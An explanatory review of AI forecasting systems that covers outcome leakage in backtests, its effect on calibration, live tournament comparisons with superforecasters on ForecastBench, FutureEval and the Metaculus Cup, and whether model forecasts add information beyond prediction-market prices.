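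Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) give a much smaller estimate in *AIA Forecaster*, a report on a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater. They estimated that 1.65% of the system's search results leaked. Removing every response that their detector flagged changed the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161, and scoring the most heavily flagged questions as 50% guesses raised it to 0.1166. But the detector missed 9 of the 25 leaks in a sample they checked by hand, and neither adjustment corrects for missed leaks.

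The two teams used different search services and questions, so both results may be right. Leakage also depends on the age of the questions. El Lahib and colleagues found later information on 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 but only 27% for those from 2025, because recent pages have had less time to change. An estimate of leakage from one backtest is therefore a poor guide to leakage in another.

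Leaks from memory are harder to measure. Zhang and Stadie show that a common check, whether a model does better on events before its cutoff than on events after it, doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an outcome, and compared the earlier questions with the later ones. Four of the five models still appeared to leak, with differences of up to 0.061 in Brier score. This happens because a model legitimately knows more about the world close to its cutoff, and its knowledge becomes less useful as time passes.

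In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, human forecasters found the earlier and later questions about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, so difficulty does not explain the gap. In another comparison, on questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1, which had an earlier cutoff, scored 0.204. DeepSeek may have memorised some outcomes, but it also had more recent background knowledge, so leakage may not account for the whole difference.

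#### Planting leaks on purpose

Zhang and Stadie measured leakage by training two copies of a Qwen model on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. Both copies gained the same background knowledge, so any difference between their scores came from the leaked outcomes. The researchers varied the number of documents about each of 988 questions.

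One document improved the Brier score by about 0.01, sixteen by about 0.04 and sixty-four by 0.063. Questions with no documents showed no improvement. A simple formula explains much of the pattern. Suppose a model's honest forecast is H, the outcome is Y (1 or 0), and a leak moves the forecast part of the way towards the outcome:

P = (1 − w)·H + w·Y

Here w is 0 if nothing leaks and 1 if the model knows the answer. The squared error falls from (H − Y)² to (1 − w)²(H − Y)², a reduction of

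w(2 − w)·(H − Y)²

The error falls by 75% if w is 0.5 and by 51% if w is 0.3. A vague memory of what happened can therefore improve a score almost as much as knowing the answer. The reduction is proportional to the honest error, so leaks improve scores most when the outcome is a surprise. With sixty-four documents per question, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

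#### Estimating leakage in real models

Outsiders cannot train a leak-free copy of a commercial model. Zhang and Stadie offer two substitutes:

- **A jump at the cutoff.** Background knowledge fades gradually, whereas memorised outcomes should stop at the cutoff. A sudden worsening of the score at that date therefore suggests leakage.
- **A comparison model.** A second model that cannot have memorised the outcomes shows how much of the change over time comes from background knowledge. Subtracting its change from the tested model's leaves the leakage.

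If the method gives a reliable estimate for the whole backtest, the tester adds that estimate to the Brier score. A measured score of 0.15 with an estimated inflation of 0.03 becomes 0.18. But the comparison model has to lose background knowledge at a rate similar to the tested model's. For one Qwen model, a well-matched comparison found no significant leakage, but a comparison with the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo gave an estimate of 0.055.

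Zhang and Stadie found a clear sign of leakage in only one current model, GPT-5.5, whose score worsened by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff relative to forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made live. However, only 60 of the questions fell before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller jump of 0.034 that was not significant. The 0.078 figure is also not a reliable correction for GPT-5.5's overall score, because the same kind of estimate was about twice the true average inflation in the experiment with planted leaks. Five other models showed no significant leakage after adjustment for background knowledge, but these tests could easily have missed an inflation of less than about 0.05, or in some cases 0.10.

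#### Checking the reasons for a forecast

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measure what share of the reasoning that influences a model's forecast comes from after the date limit. They split the model's explanation into separate claims, check when each one became public, and show the model different combinations of the claims to see how much each affects the forecast. They also built TimeSPEC, a system that searches for news, discards claims that fail the date check, and forecasts from the rest.

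The table gives the leaked share, in percent, on 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs.

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date limit | 5.2 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Search with a date filter | 13.1 | 8.9 | 4.7 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Adding a date-filtered search multiplied the leaked share by 2.5 to 4.7, and TimeSPEC then cut that share by 83% to 89%. The true shares are probably higher, because the method examines only the reasons a model gives. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found that a model's explanation can show no sign of leaked information even when its forecast relies on it.

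The effect on performance depended on the task. In one task, Qwen predicted how stocks would rank by their returns over the six months from December 2019, before anyone knew about COVID-19. On a scale where random ranking scores 0.5, it scored 0.704 when told to respect the date limit and 0.613 with TimeSPEC, so nearly half of its apparent skill disappeared. When it predicted US Supreme Court decisions, its score hardly changed (0.815 and 0.818), probably because the arguments and precedents were already public.

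A model may also know an outcome without using it in its forecast. In *FinCutBench*, GPT-5.6-Sol could recall 87% of companies' quarterly earnings from before its knowledge began to fade, and 31% from after it had faded. But when it forecast earnings from older company documents, its error did not rise significantly more than that of a much older model. Recall alone therefore doesn't show how much a model's forecasts benefited from remembered outcomes.

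### How leaks distort calibration

A single leaked page can make a model almost certain of an outcome. *LEAF* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had to forecast, as of June 2025, which leader would be the first to leave office by the end of the year. Unscreened search results included an article from September, and the model gave one outcome a probability of 92%, which looks like justified confidence in a backtest. When the results were screened for later information, the model gave the same outcome 0%.

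Leaks can also make an overconfident model look calibrated. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on each of 300 questions. The answers to 200 of them leaked, and it gets all of those right. It gets 70% of the other 100 right. That makes 270 of 300, or 90%, so its ECE is zero. In live use nothing leaks, so it is right only 70% of the time at 90% confidence, and its ECE is 0.20.

A calibrated model, on the other hand, can look too cautious. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence on every question and is right 70% of the time when nothing leaks. In the backtest, half the answers leak. The model gets all of those right but still says 70%, so it is right 85% of the time overall. A developer who trusts the backtest will recalibrate the model to say 85%:

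| | Confidence | Right in backtest | Backtest ECE | Right live | Live ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 70% | 85% | 0.15 | 70% | 0 |
| After recalibration | 85% | 85% | 0 | 70% | 0.15 |

The correction removes the error in the backtest but creates an equally large one in live use. If the developer uses temperature scaling, the same formula will also turn a 90% forecast into a 99% one.

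What Zhang and Stadie found about surprises makes the problem worse. The best evidence that a forecaster is overconfident is an event it called 95% likely that did not happen. If a leak moves that forecast halfway to the outcome, it becomes 47.5% and no longer counts as a confident mistake. The same leak raises a correct 95% forecast to 97.5%. The backtest then contains many confident successes and few of the failures that would have shown the forecaster was overconfident.

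Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge too much, so they use Platt scaling to push forecasts away from 50%. This correction is probably sound if their low estimate of leakage is right, but fitting it to a leakier backtest would be dangerous. Outcomes can also leak into the recalibration formula. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tests its formula on each forecast after fitting it to all the others, which may include forecasts of the same question from other dates. The paper warns that this may make its results optimistic.

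No one knows how much overconfidence leaky backtests cause in practice. Measuring it would require tuning one copy of a system on a leaky backtest and another on a clean one, then comparing the two on live questions.

### Defences and what they miss

The simplest defence against memorised outcomes is to test only on events that happened at least a few months after the model's stated training cutoff. Using only events after the model's release date is safer, because most developers don't change a model's weights after releasing it. Later information can still reach the model through the instructions that a company adds to every conversation. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported example from Claude's website, where the instructions mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Restricting tests to later events also leaves fewer usable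 questions, mostly short-term ones, and doesn't prevent leaks through search.

Frozen news archives prevent leaks from pages that change after publication. *FutureSim* (2026) replays events day by day from an archive of 7.36 million articles and lets models read only those published up to the simulated date. But an archive cannot remove what a model learned in training, and a modern search tool may still rank old articles using associations it learned from later events. Keyword matching would avoid this ranking problem but finds less relevant articles.

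Late reporting can also leak answers. If a newspaper reports an event weeks after it happened, a question written from that article is dated too late, and earlier articles in the archive may already contain the answer. To guard against this, Chandak and colleagues left a month between the latest news the forecaster could see and each question's resolution. For their final test, they also had a model search the web for the earliest date on which each answer was known. These precautions deprive the forecaster of recent news it would have in real use. As *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) points out, a small archive also covers less than the live web and works differently, so even a backtest without leaks may give an inaccurate estimate of how a system will perform.

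FABench, described in Wang, Wang and Deng's *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), combines an archive with a live web search that it screens for later information. Screening is imperfect. Even after *LEAF*'s fact-checking, experts found later information in 8 of 500 event descriptions. Removing pages that reveal the outcome can also bias a test in the model's favour, because those pages may originally have pointed the other way and would have misled a forecaster at the time.

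Live tests are the only complete defence against leaked outcomes, because the outcomes don't exist yet. They don't stop a model from copying human forecasts, and the first results come from questions that settle quickly. They are also too slow for trying out many versions of a system, so developers will probably keep tuning on backtests. Alur and colleagues used both methods. After backtesting, they ran their finished system on open prediction markets every night for a week, which tests whether it performs as well when outcomes can't leak.

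## How do AI forecasters do in live tournaments?

By the summer of 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as top human forecasters in live tournaments. A forecasting system is a language model plus the search tools, prompts and averaging steps that its makers add. Accuracy here combines calibration with discrimination, and tournament organisers have published much less about calibration alone.

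### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is a forecasting test from the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Epoch AI, the Institute collects new questions and outcomes every night and draws the questions for each round from this collection. Half of a system's score comes from dataset questions, which a program writes by filling templates with data such as share prices, interest rates and records of armed conflict. The other half comes from market questions, which the Institute takes from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Entrants to the tournament leaderboard may use any tools they like.

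The superforecasters answered questions only in mid-2024, so they have none in common with the newest systems. The Institute therefore compares them using difficulty-adjusted Brier scores. As a simplified example, suppose the superforecasters scored 0.10 on the 2024 questions and a new system scored 0.12 on the 2026 questions. If forecasters who answered both sets averaged 0.15 on the first and 0.19 on the second, the second set was harder by 0.04. Subtracting this from the new system's score gives 0.08, which is better than the superforecasters' 0.10.

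The comparison depends on the forecasters that link the two sets of questions. If these are older models whose knowledge has gone out of date, the 2026 questions will look harder than they were, and the comparison will overestimate the new system's skill.

### From a clear lead to a statistical tie

In October 2025, the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101, according to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of the field. The median forecast of the general public had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year.

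The Institute then opened the benchmark to outside teams. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that by January 2026, entries from xAI and Cassi, an AI forecasting company, were tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. They estimated that this gap equalled about a year of progress and extrapolated that LLMs would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

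In March 2026 the Institute began reporting a Brier Index, on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The published figures fit the formula 100 × (1 − √BS), where BS is the Brier score. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that in April the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the highest-scoring AI system scored 75.8. By that formula, their Brier scores were 0.039 and 0.059.

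Index figures from different dates are not comparable. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the market scores, found that the superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their adjusted score stayed the same, because the scale's reference point had moved. On the later scale, the superforecasters' index is about 75.6, and the index for Cassi's May 2026 entry is 76.6. Comparing Cassi's figure with the superforecasters' April figure of 80.3 would wrongly put the superforecasters ahead.

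AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July, reported that the superforecasters still had the best overall score, but several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. Cassi's system came closest, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a superforecaster lead at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's.

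A small real gap between the systems and the superforecasters would often produce p-values like these, so the results don't show that the two are equal. A p-value of 0.14 is itself weak evidence that a gap exists. The Institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

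The Institute also keeps a preliminary leaderboard, which ranks new entries on dataset questions only. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on this board. Such early leads can disappear. Good Judgment notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March, but only one still did in mid-April, after more questions had resolved.

The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results from it by early December.

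### The dispute over the human baseline

The sharpest criticism comes from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses. It has a commercial interest in the outcome, but several of its objections concern facts about the design that the Institute doesn't dispute.

*Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's response to the July report, mainly objects that improving machines are being compared with human forecasts from 2024. The Institute lists the same problem among its caveats, says that the statistical extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and planned the new round to address the problem. Good Judgment replies that repeating the same design would only make the human forecasts more recent. It objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, on many questions, with little chance to revise their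 forecasts. About eight of them answered each question, whereas Good Judgment's own basic service uses at least sixteen, who discuss the question and update their forecasts as news comes in. Research from the Good Judgment Project found that teams outperform individuals.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 update, *How Well Can Large Language Models Predict the Future*, made the opposite complaint. The comparison favours the humans because it sets a single model against the median of several people's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than any one person's. This applies less to the leading systems of 2026, which also average several forecasts. Both complaints are reasonable because "superforecaster level" could mean one person, a median of eight people working separately, or a team, and each is harder to match than the one before.

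Good Judgment also objects that dataset questions have long records and clear base rates, which suit a machine that can process a lot of data quickly. The question templates are now public, so developers can prepare for them, whereas the superforecasters saw them for the first time. Some market questions are similar, such as the Institute's examples of whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

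The Institute agrees that dataset questions may favour language models, so it gives more weight to Cassi's result on market questions. It planned to change the dataset questions in autumn 2026 and to add questions answered with a range of values. Neither change would make a question about Messi similar to the political questions that Good Judgment's clients ask. A separate problem is that systems may do well on market questions by following the market price.

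In a survey that the Institute published in February 2026, one superforecaster warned that with enough entries, some system would eventually pass the human score by luck, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. If 20 slightly weaker systems each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real entries share questions and often models, so their chances are not independent and the true figure is lower. In the same survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

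### FutureEval

A tournament that recruits human forecasters again each season avoids a frozen human baseline. Metaculus has run one since 2024, first as the AI Benchmarking Series and now as FutureEval. It hires ten "Pros", forecasters with excellent records on its site, to answer some of the same questions as the AI systems, which it calls "bots".

In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored the bots on 297 questions and the Pros on 99 of those. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts or discussion, so they couldn't copy them, but they had slightly fresher news because they forecast in the last hour and a half before a question closed. Metaculus formed a team of the ten bots that scored best on the questions the Pros had not answered. For yes-or-no questions, it compared the median of the team's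 forecasts with the Pros' median. Choosing the team by scores on the shared questions would have favored bots that got lucky on them, making the team look better than it was.

The head-to-head score for a question that resolves yes is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

For a question that resolves "no", the formula uses the probabilities of "no". If the bots' forecast is 60% and the Pros' is 80%, the bots lose 29 points if the event happens and gain 69 if it doesn't. An average of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative average means the Pros did better.

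For scale, Metaculus describes a forecaster who randomly says either 30% or 70% about events that have a 50% chance. This forecaster loses about nine points per question to an opponent who says 50%. The last column applies the same comparison to each season.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Equivalent random error on a 50% event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | says 28% or 72% |
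| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | says 30% or 70% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | says 23% or 77% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | says 21% or 79% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | says 42% or 58% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 | says 46% or 54% |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), except for the interval, which is calculated from his reported p-value of 0.935. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise, and chance could easily explain the difference. The method also differed between seasons. In Q4 2024, the "team" was a single bot because Metaculus's rule then selected only the best one.

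The large change came between Q2 2025 and spring 2026. The narrower interval for spring suggests that the bots' and Pros' forecasts had become more alike, as well as closer in accuracy. The head-to-head score typically varied by about 42 points between questions in Q2 2025 and by about 18 in spring 2026. Metaculus notes that Pros use language models too, so the bots are probably now as accurate as people who have AI assistance.

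Individual Pros are still ahead of individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. The Pros may lead as individuals but not as a team because they could see each other's forecasts. That would make their errors similar, so taking the median would remove less of the error.

The spring results also varied by question type. The bot team scored −2.5 on yes-or-no questions and −5.0 on multiple-choice questions, but +3.5 on questions that asked for a number. The near-tie is therefore partly due to numerical questions. Earlier tournaments either left these out or the Pros did better on them. Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Its software rejects extremely bad numerical forecasts, which protects bots from their worst errors.

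Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that Pros had led every Metaculus comparison by a large margin, and Metaculus had said the same in May. The spring and summer results have since made that argument out of date. They don't cover the longer-range questions that Good Judgment also raised, because every FutureEval question resolves within a few months. But ForecastBench and FutureEval have different weaknesses, and on both, the best systems now perform close to top human forecasters on short-term questions.

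### The Metaculus Cup and bets on linked questions

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest that ranks people and bots together. It has about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which search for news and combine five forecasts from one model. The best of these bots finished 37th of 551 in summer 2025, 23rd of 539 in autumn 2025 and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. Those ranks look better than they are because most entrants answer few questions. Among people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the same bots came 37th of 51, 23rd of 42 and 33rd of 54.

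More elaborate systems have done better. One from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI systems are equal to human forecasters.

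One reason for caution is that a bold forecast about one event can decide a fifty-question contest if several questions depend on that event. Suppose a ceasefire has a 50% chance of holding, and ten questions, such as whether a border reopens, a summit takes place, or the oil price falls below a certain level, will all resolve yes if it holds and no if it doesn't. One entrant forecasts 60% on all ten, while every other entrant forecasts 50%.

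The Cup's peer score compares the logarithm of a forecaster's probability with the logarithms of the other entrants' probabilities. For simplicity, we assume that nobody changes a forecast while the questions are open.

| | Ceasefire holds | Ceasefire fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Says 60% | +182 | −223 | −20 |
| Says 70% | +336 | −511 | −87 |
| Says 90% | +588 | −1,609 | −511 |

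The stance loses points on average, as it must under a proper scoring rule, but half the time, moving from 50% to 60% earns 182 points. Only 128 points separated first place from fifth in the interim table of the summer Cup, so an entrant who wants to win would do well to take the risk. With hundreds of entrants, some will also hold an unusual view of the ceasefire sincerely, and if the outcome matches it, they will be near the top.

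If the ten questions were unrelated, the gains and losses would mostly cancel, and the typical swing from saying 60% throughout would be about 64 points, compared with 203 when all ten depend on one event. Linked questions also make calibration tests noisier, because the ten forecasts are really a single observation. The bold entrant's forecasts of 60% look severely underconfident if the ceasefire holds and all ten come true, and severely overconfident if it fails.

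Metaculus reduces the problem in FutureEval by giving some linked questions less weight. If each of the ten ceasefire questions had a weight of one-tenth, together they would count as one question, and the bold entrant would gain 18 points or lose 22. In spring 2026 Metaculus used such weights on the questions that only bots answered, and the same ten bots would have been the top ten without them. The questions that Pros answered all had full weight. If some of those were linked, the published intervals are too narrow.

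Linked questions can also reward real skill. In Q4 2024, Metaculus split many multiple-choice questions into separate yes-or-no questions, whose probabilities should add up to 100%. The season before, the bots' probabilities for such groups often added up to more than 150%. The winning bot, pgodzinai, forecast related questions as a group. Its maker, Phil Godzin, thought this might explain much of its success.

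### Are the bots calibrated?

The clearest published comparison of calibration between a bot and the Pros comes from Q4 2024. Metaculus plotted reliability diagrams for the bot pgodzinai and for the Pros' median, and both appeared well calibrated. The Pros were better at discrimination, meaning they separated questions that resolved yes from those that resolved no more widely. Their average forecast was 44 percentage points higher on the yes questions, compared with 26 points for pgodzinai. The Pros also made more extreme forecasts. Their lowest fifth averaged 2% and their highest fifth 87%, compared with 7% and 76% for the bot.

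The bots appeared underconfident the season before. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans* reports differences of 36 points for the Pros and 21 for the bot team. The bots' main weakness in both seasons was having less knowledge than the Pros.

The diagrams include too few forecasts to rule out sizeable calibration errors. Each of their five groups holds perhaps 20 to 25 forecasts. With that few, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily be 17 points off the diagonal by chance for forecasts near 50%.

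Metaculus also lists the five questions on which pgodzinai did worst against the Pros. The bot gave each of them 23% or less, and all five happened. Metaculus calculates that this would occur less than once in a thousand times if the bot's forecasts were right. But picking out any forecaster's five worst results will turn up something improbable. On the bot's five best questions, the Pros gave probabilities from 62% to 91%, and none of the events happened. By the same calculation, the chance of this was about one in two thousand if the Pros' forecasts were right. One of these five questions asked whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year. The bot said 3% because it had the company's value wrong by a factor of three, but it still scored better than the Pros.

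Some of pgodzinai's good calibration may come from Godzin's prompt rather than from the models. Godzin told the models that they had been overconfident in the past and that about 35% of Metaculus questions resolve yes, which was close to the actual share that season, about a third. pgodzinai might be less well calibrated on a site where a different share of questions resolve yes.

Most bots were probably less well calibrated than the winner. Using forecasts from the first half of 2025, Metaculus found that Platt scaling lowered the bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Platt scaling cannot improve discrimination, so the gain must come from reducing calibration error. A drop of that size means the root-mean-square difference between the bots' probabilities and the observed frequencies was at least 13 percentage points, though some of that may be chance.

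The evidence is thinner for the systems that reached parity in 2026. The Institute's July report has no reliability diagram or calibration figure for any system, and Metaculus's spring report doesn't separate calibration from accuracy. Cassi told the Institute that it doesn't recalibrate its forecasts because current models are already broadly well calibrated, and De Neufville writes that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident in their reasoning, but neither gives numbers.

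The Pros may have made more extreme forecasts than the bot team in the spring. They beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, so the two sides were nearly equal on average. More extreme forecasts by the Pros would produce this pattern. If the Pros say 90% and the bots 80%, the Pros win by 12 points when the event happens and lose by 69 when it doesn't. They tie on average if such events happen about 85% of the time, in which case the Pros are slightly overconfident and the bots slightly underconfident. This explanation would fit the Q4 2024 finding that Pros go further from 50%, but only the individual forecasts could confirm it.

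### What the system adds to the model

The bots that Metaculus runs itself share a prompt and differ mainly in the language model, so comparing them shows how much the model matters. In spring 2026, the best bot used GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort and had an average peer score of 11.3 points per question against the other Metaculus bots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.9 and GPT-5.2 scored 8.6, a gap too small to rank one above the other. Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. This is hard to reconcile with the KalshiBench claim that longer reasoning harms forecasts, although peer scores don't measure calibration separately.

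For the first year, a bot needed little more than a good model to do well. A simple Metaculus bot won the tournament in Q1 2025, and another came second of 96 in Q2. The best simple bot then fell to 14th in autumn 2025 and 18th in spring 2026, as other entrants adopted the same models and built more elaborate systems around them. In autumn 2025, the five best of these systems beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the advantage was equivalent to between six months and a year of model progress; Metaculus estimates about nine months.

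It is harder to say which additions help. Metaculus surveys the bots' makers each season, and Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* covers 39 of them from autumn 2025. Several practices went with higher scores that season, but Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, the spring 2026 survey, mostly failed to find the same links:

| Practice | Correlation with score, autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
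|---|---|---|
| Using more research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Capping very high and low forecasts | 0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Working out base rates explicitly | 0.38 (prize winners only) | 0.02 |
| Hours spent on development | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The spring survey tested 33 features across about 40 bots, and none correlated significantly with performance after correction for the number of tests. The strongest correlation, 0.42, was for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast. Using any Claude Opus model had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01), and using Claude Opus 4.6 had a weak one (0.16). Opus 4.6 had tied for the best score on ConfidenceBench, which tests confidence on questions with known answers. If calibration on such tests carried over strongly to live forecasting, bots built on Opus 4.6 should have done noticeably better than the others. The survey is too small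 to rule out a modest benefit, and a bot's maker may matter more than its model.

AI forecasters clearly need search, whichever provider they use. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eleven bots on the same model with different search setups and found no clear winner. But removing search from Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster made its Brier score 3.6 times as high in a live test on 64 market questions, according to Metaculus. The full system scored 0.100, so without search it would have scored about 0.36, well above the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A forecaster can only score that badly by being confidently wrong, so access to news was limiting the system's overconfidence on these questions.

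Averaging bots' forecasts helps up to a point. The best bot of spring 2026 scored −4.5 against the Pros on its own, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. In summer, the median of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

Recalibration may be becoming less useful. It helped bots in 2025, but in spring 2026, bots that used a formula to push their forecasts away from 50% tended to do worse (correlation −0.30, not significant after correction). Cassi's remark about calibration suggests that newer models may hedge less than older ones. If they do, the same formula will make them overconfident.

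The two outside entries that tied on ForecastBench in January 2026 used very different methods. xAI gave an early version of Grok 4.20 search tools, asked it for eight forecasts and averaged them. Cassi used older models, o3 and GPT-5, and had them break each question into parts, search for each part, filter the results and forecast as a group. This process seems to have made up for the older models. But one step compared the forecast with the market price, when one existed, and let a model reconsider if the two were far apart. That step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half the gap then separating it from the superforecasters.

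## Do AI forecasters know more than market prices?

On busy prediction markets, AI forecasters working alone have mostly been slightly less accurate than the market price. Some of their forecasts still seem to contain information that the price doesn't reflect, because a blend of the forecasts and the price can be more accurate than the price alone. The gains are small and clearest in markets with few traders.

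Market prices are hard to beat because anyone who spots an error can profit by trading on it. But they are also public, so a forecasting system can copy them. A system that does this gets the same Brier score as the market, and it is perfectly calibrated if the market is, meaning that contracts priced at 70 cents pay out 70% of the time, and so on for other prices. But its users could have looked up those prices themselves, and the system has no price to copy when they ask about an event with no market.

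### How well calibrated are the prices?

A forecast copied from the market also repeats the market's errors. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) measured these errors using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le fitted a Platt scaling formula to the prices for each combination of topic and time to resolution. A slope above 1 means prices were too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they were too extreme. The last column shows how often a contract priced at 70 cents would have paid out, calculated from the slope alone.

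| Kalshi contracts | Slope | Real chance at 70 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, two days to a week before | 1.83 | 83% |
| Sports, more than a month before | 1.74 | 81% |
| Sports, 12 to 24 hours before | 1.05 | 71% |
| Weather, less than an hour before | 0.69 | 64% |

Political prices were also too close to 50% on Polymarket. The exact slopes are less certain because many political contracts depend on the same election. Le also estimates that about half of the variation between slopes is noise. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) warns that one calibration curve for a whole exchange can hide opposite errors in different kinds of market. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) reports that the direction of the error varies even within sport.

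A system can therefore beat the market price without any other information about the event. If political contracts priced at 70 cents pay out 83% of the time, changing those forecasts from 70% to 83% improves the expected Brier score by 0.017. A fair test of whether a system has information beyond the price must compare its forecasts with recalibrated prices as well as raw ones.

### Telling knowledge from copying

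When comparing a forecaster with the market, the timing of the price matters most. A price from the market's last day reflects news that an earlier forecast could not have used, and a price older than the forecast gives the forecaster an unfair advantage. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared models with the Manifold price on the date of each model's training cutoff. Even then, the models' Brier scores (lower is better) were 1.6 to 2.6 times the market's.

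A tester can also withhold the price by removing it from the prompt and blocking market websites. This shows how well the system forecasts without the price, though it may still find the odds in news articles.

The most informative test is whether a blend of the forecast and the price beats the price. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when it will. Let g be the price, f the model's forecast and y the outcome. The blend moves the price part of the way towards the forecast:

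h = g + λ(f − g)

Write d = f − g for the disagreement and e = g − y for the market's error. The best weight and the resulting drop in Brier score are

λ = −E[de] / E[d²]  and  gain = (E[de])² / E[d²]

where E means the average over questions. If the model copies the price, d is always zero and there is no gain. If it adds random noise to the price, d is unrelated to the market's error and there is again no gain. The blend helps only if the model tends to be above the price when the price is too low, or below it when the price is too high. (A model that is reliably wrong would also help, with a negative weight.)

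A model can pass this test while being less accurate than the market. Suppose the market price is 60% on every question. The model's forecast is 80% on half of the questions, 65% of which resolve yes, and 40% on the other half, 55% of which resolve yes. The market's Brier score is 0.24 and the model's is 0.26, where lower is better. A blend with one quarter of the weight on the model and the rest on the market gives forecasts of 65% and 55%, which match the actual rates, and scores 0.2375.

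### The Copier Line

ForecastBench shows its entrants the market price, so their scores on market questions reflect both copying and knowledge. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis from August 2026, tried to separate the two by calculating what an entrant would score by submitting the price unchanged. It used ForecastBench's Brier Index, where higher is better.

| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions |
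|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own model runs, no price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, price shown | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's May 2026 system | 76.6 |

Seeing the price added about 16 points to the scores of ForecastBench's own models, yet they would have done better by repeating it.

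The analysis also compared each of 527 entries with the market by subtracting the market's Brier score from the entry's. It then redrew the questions at random 2,000 times to see how much each difference varied. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price. None was significantly better, but Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's.

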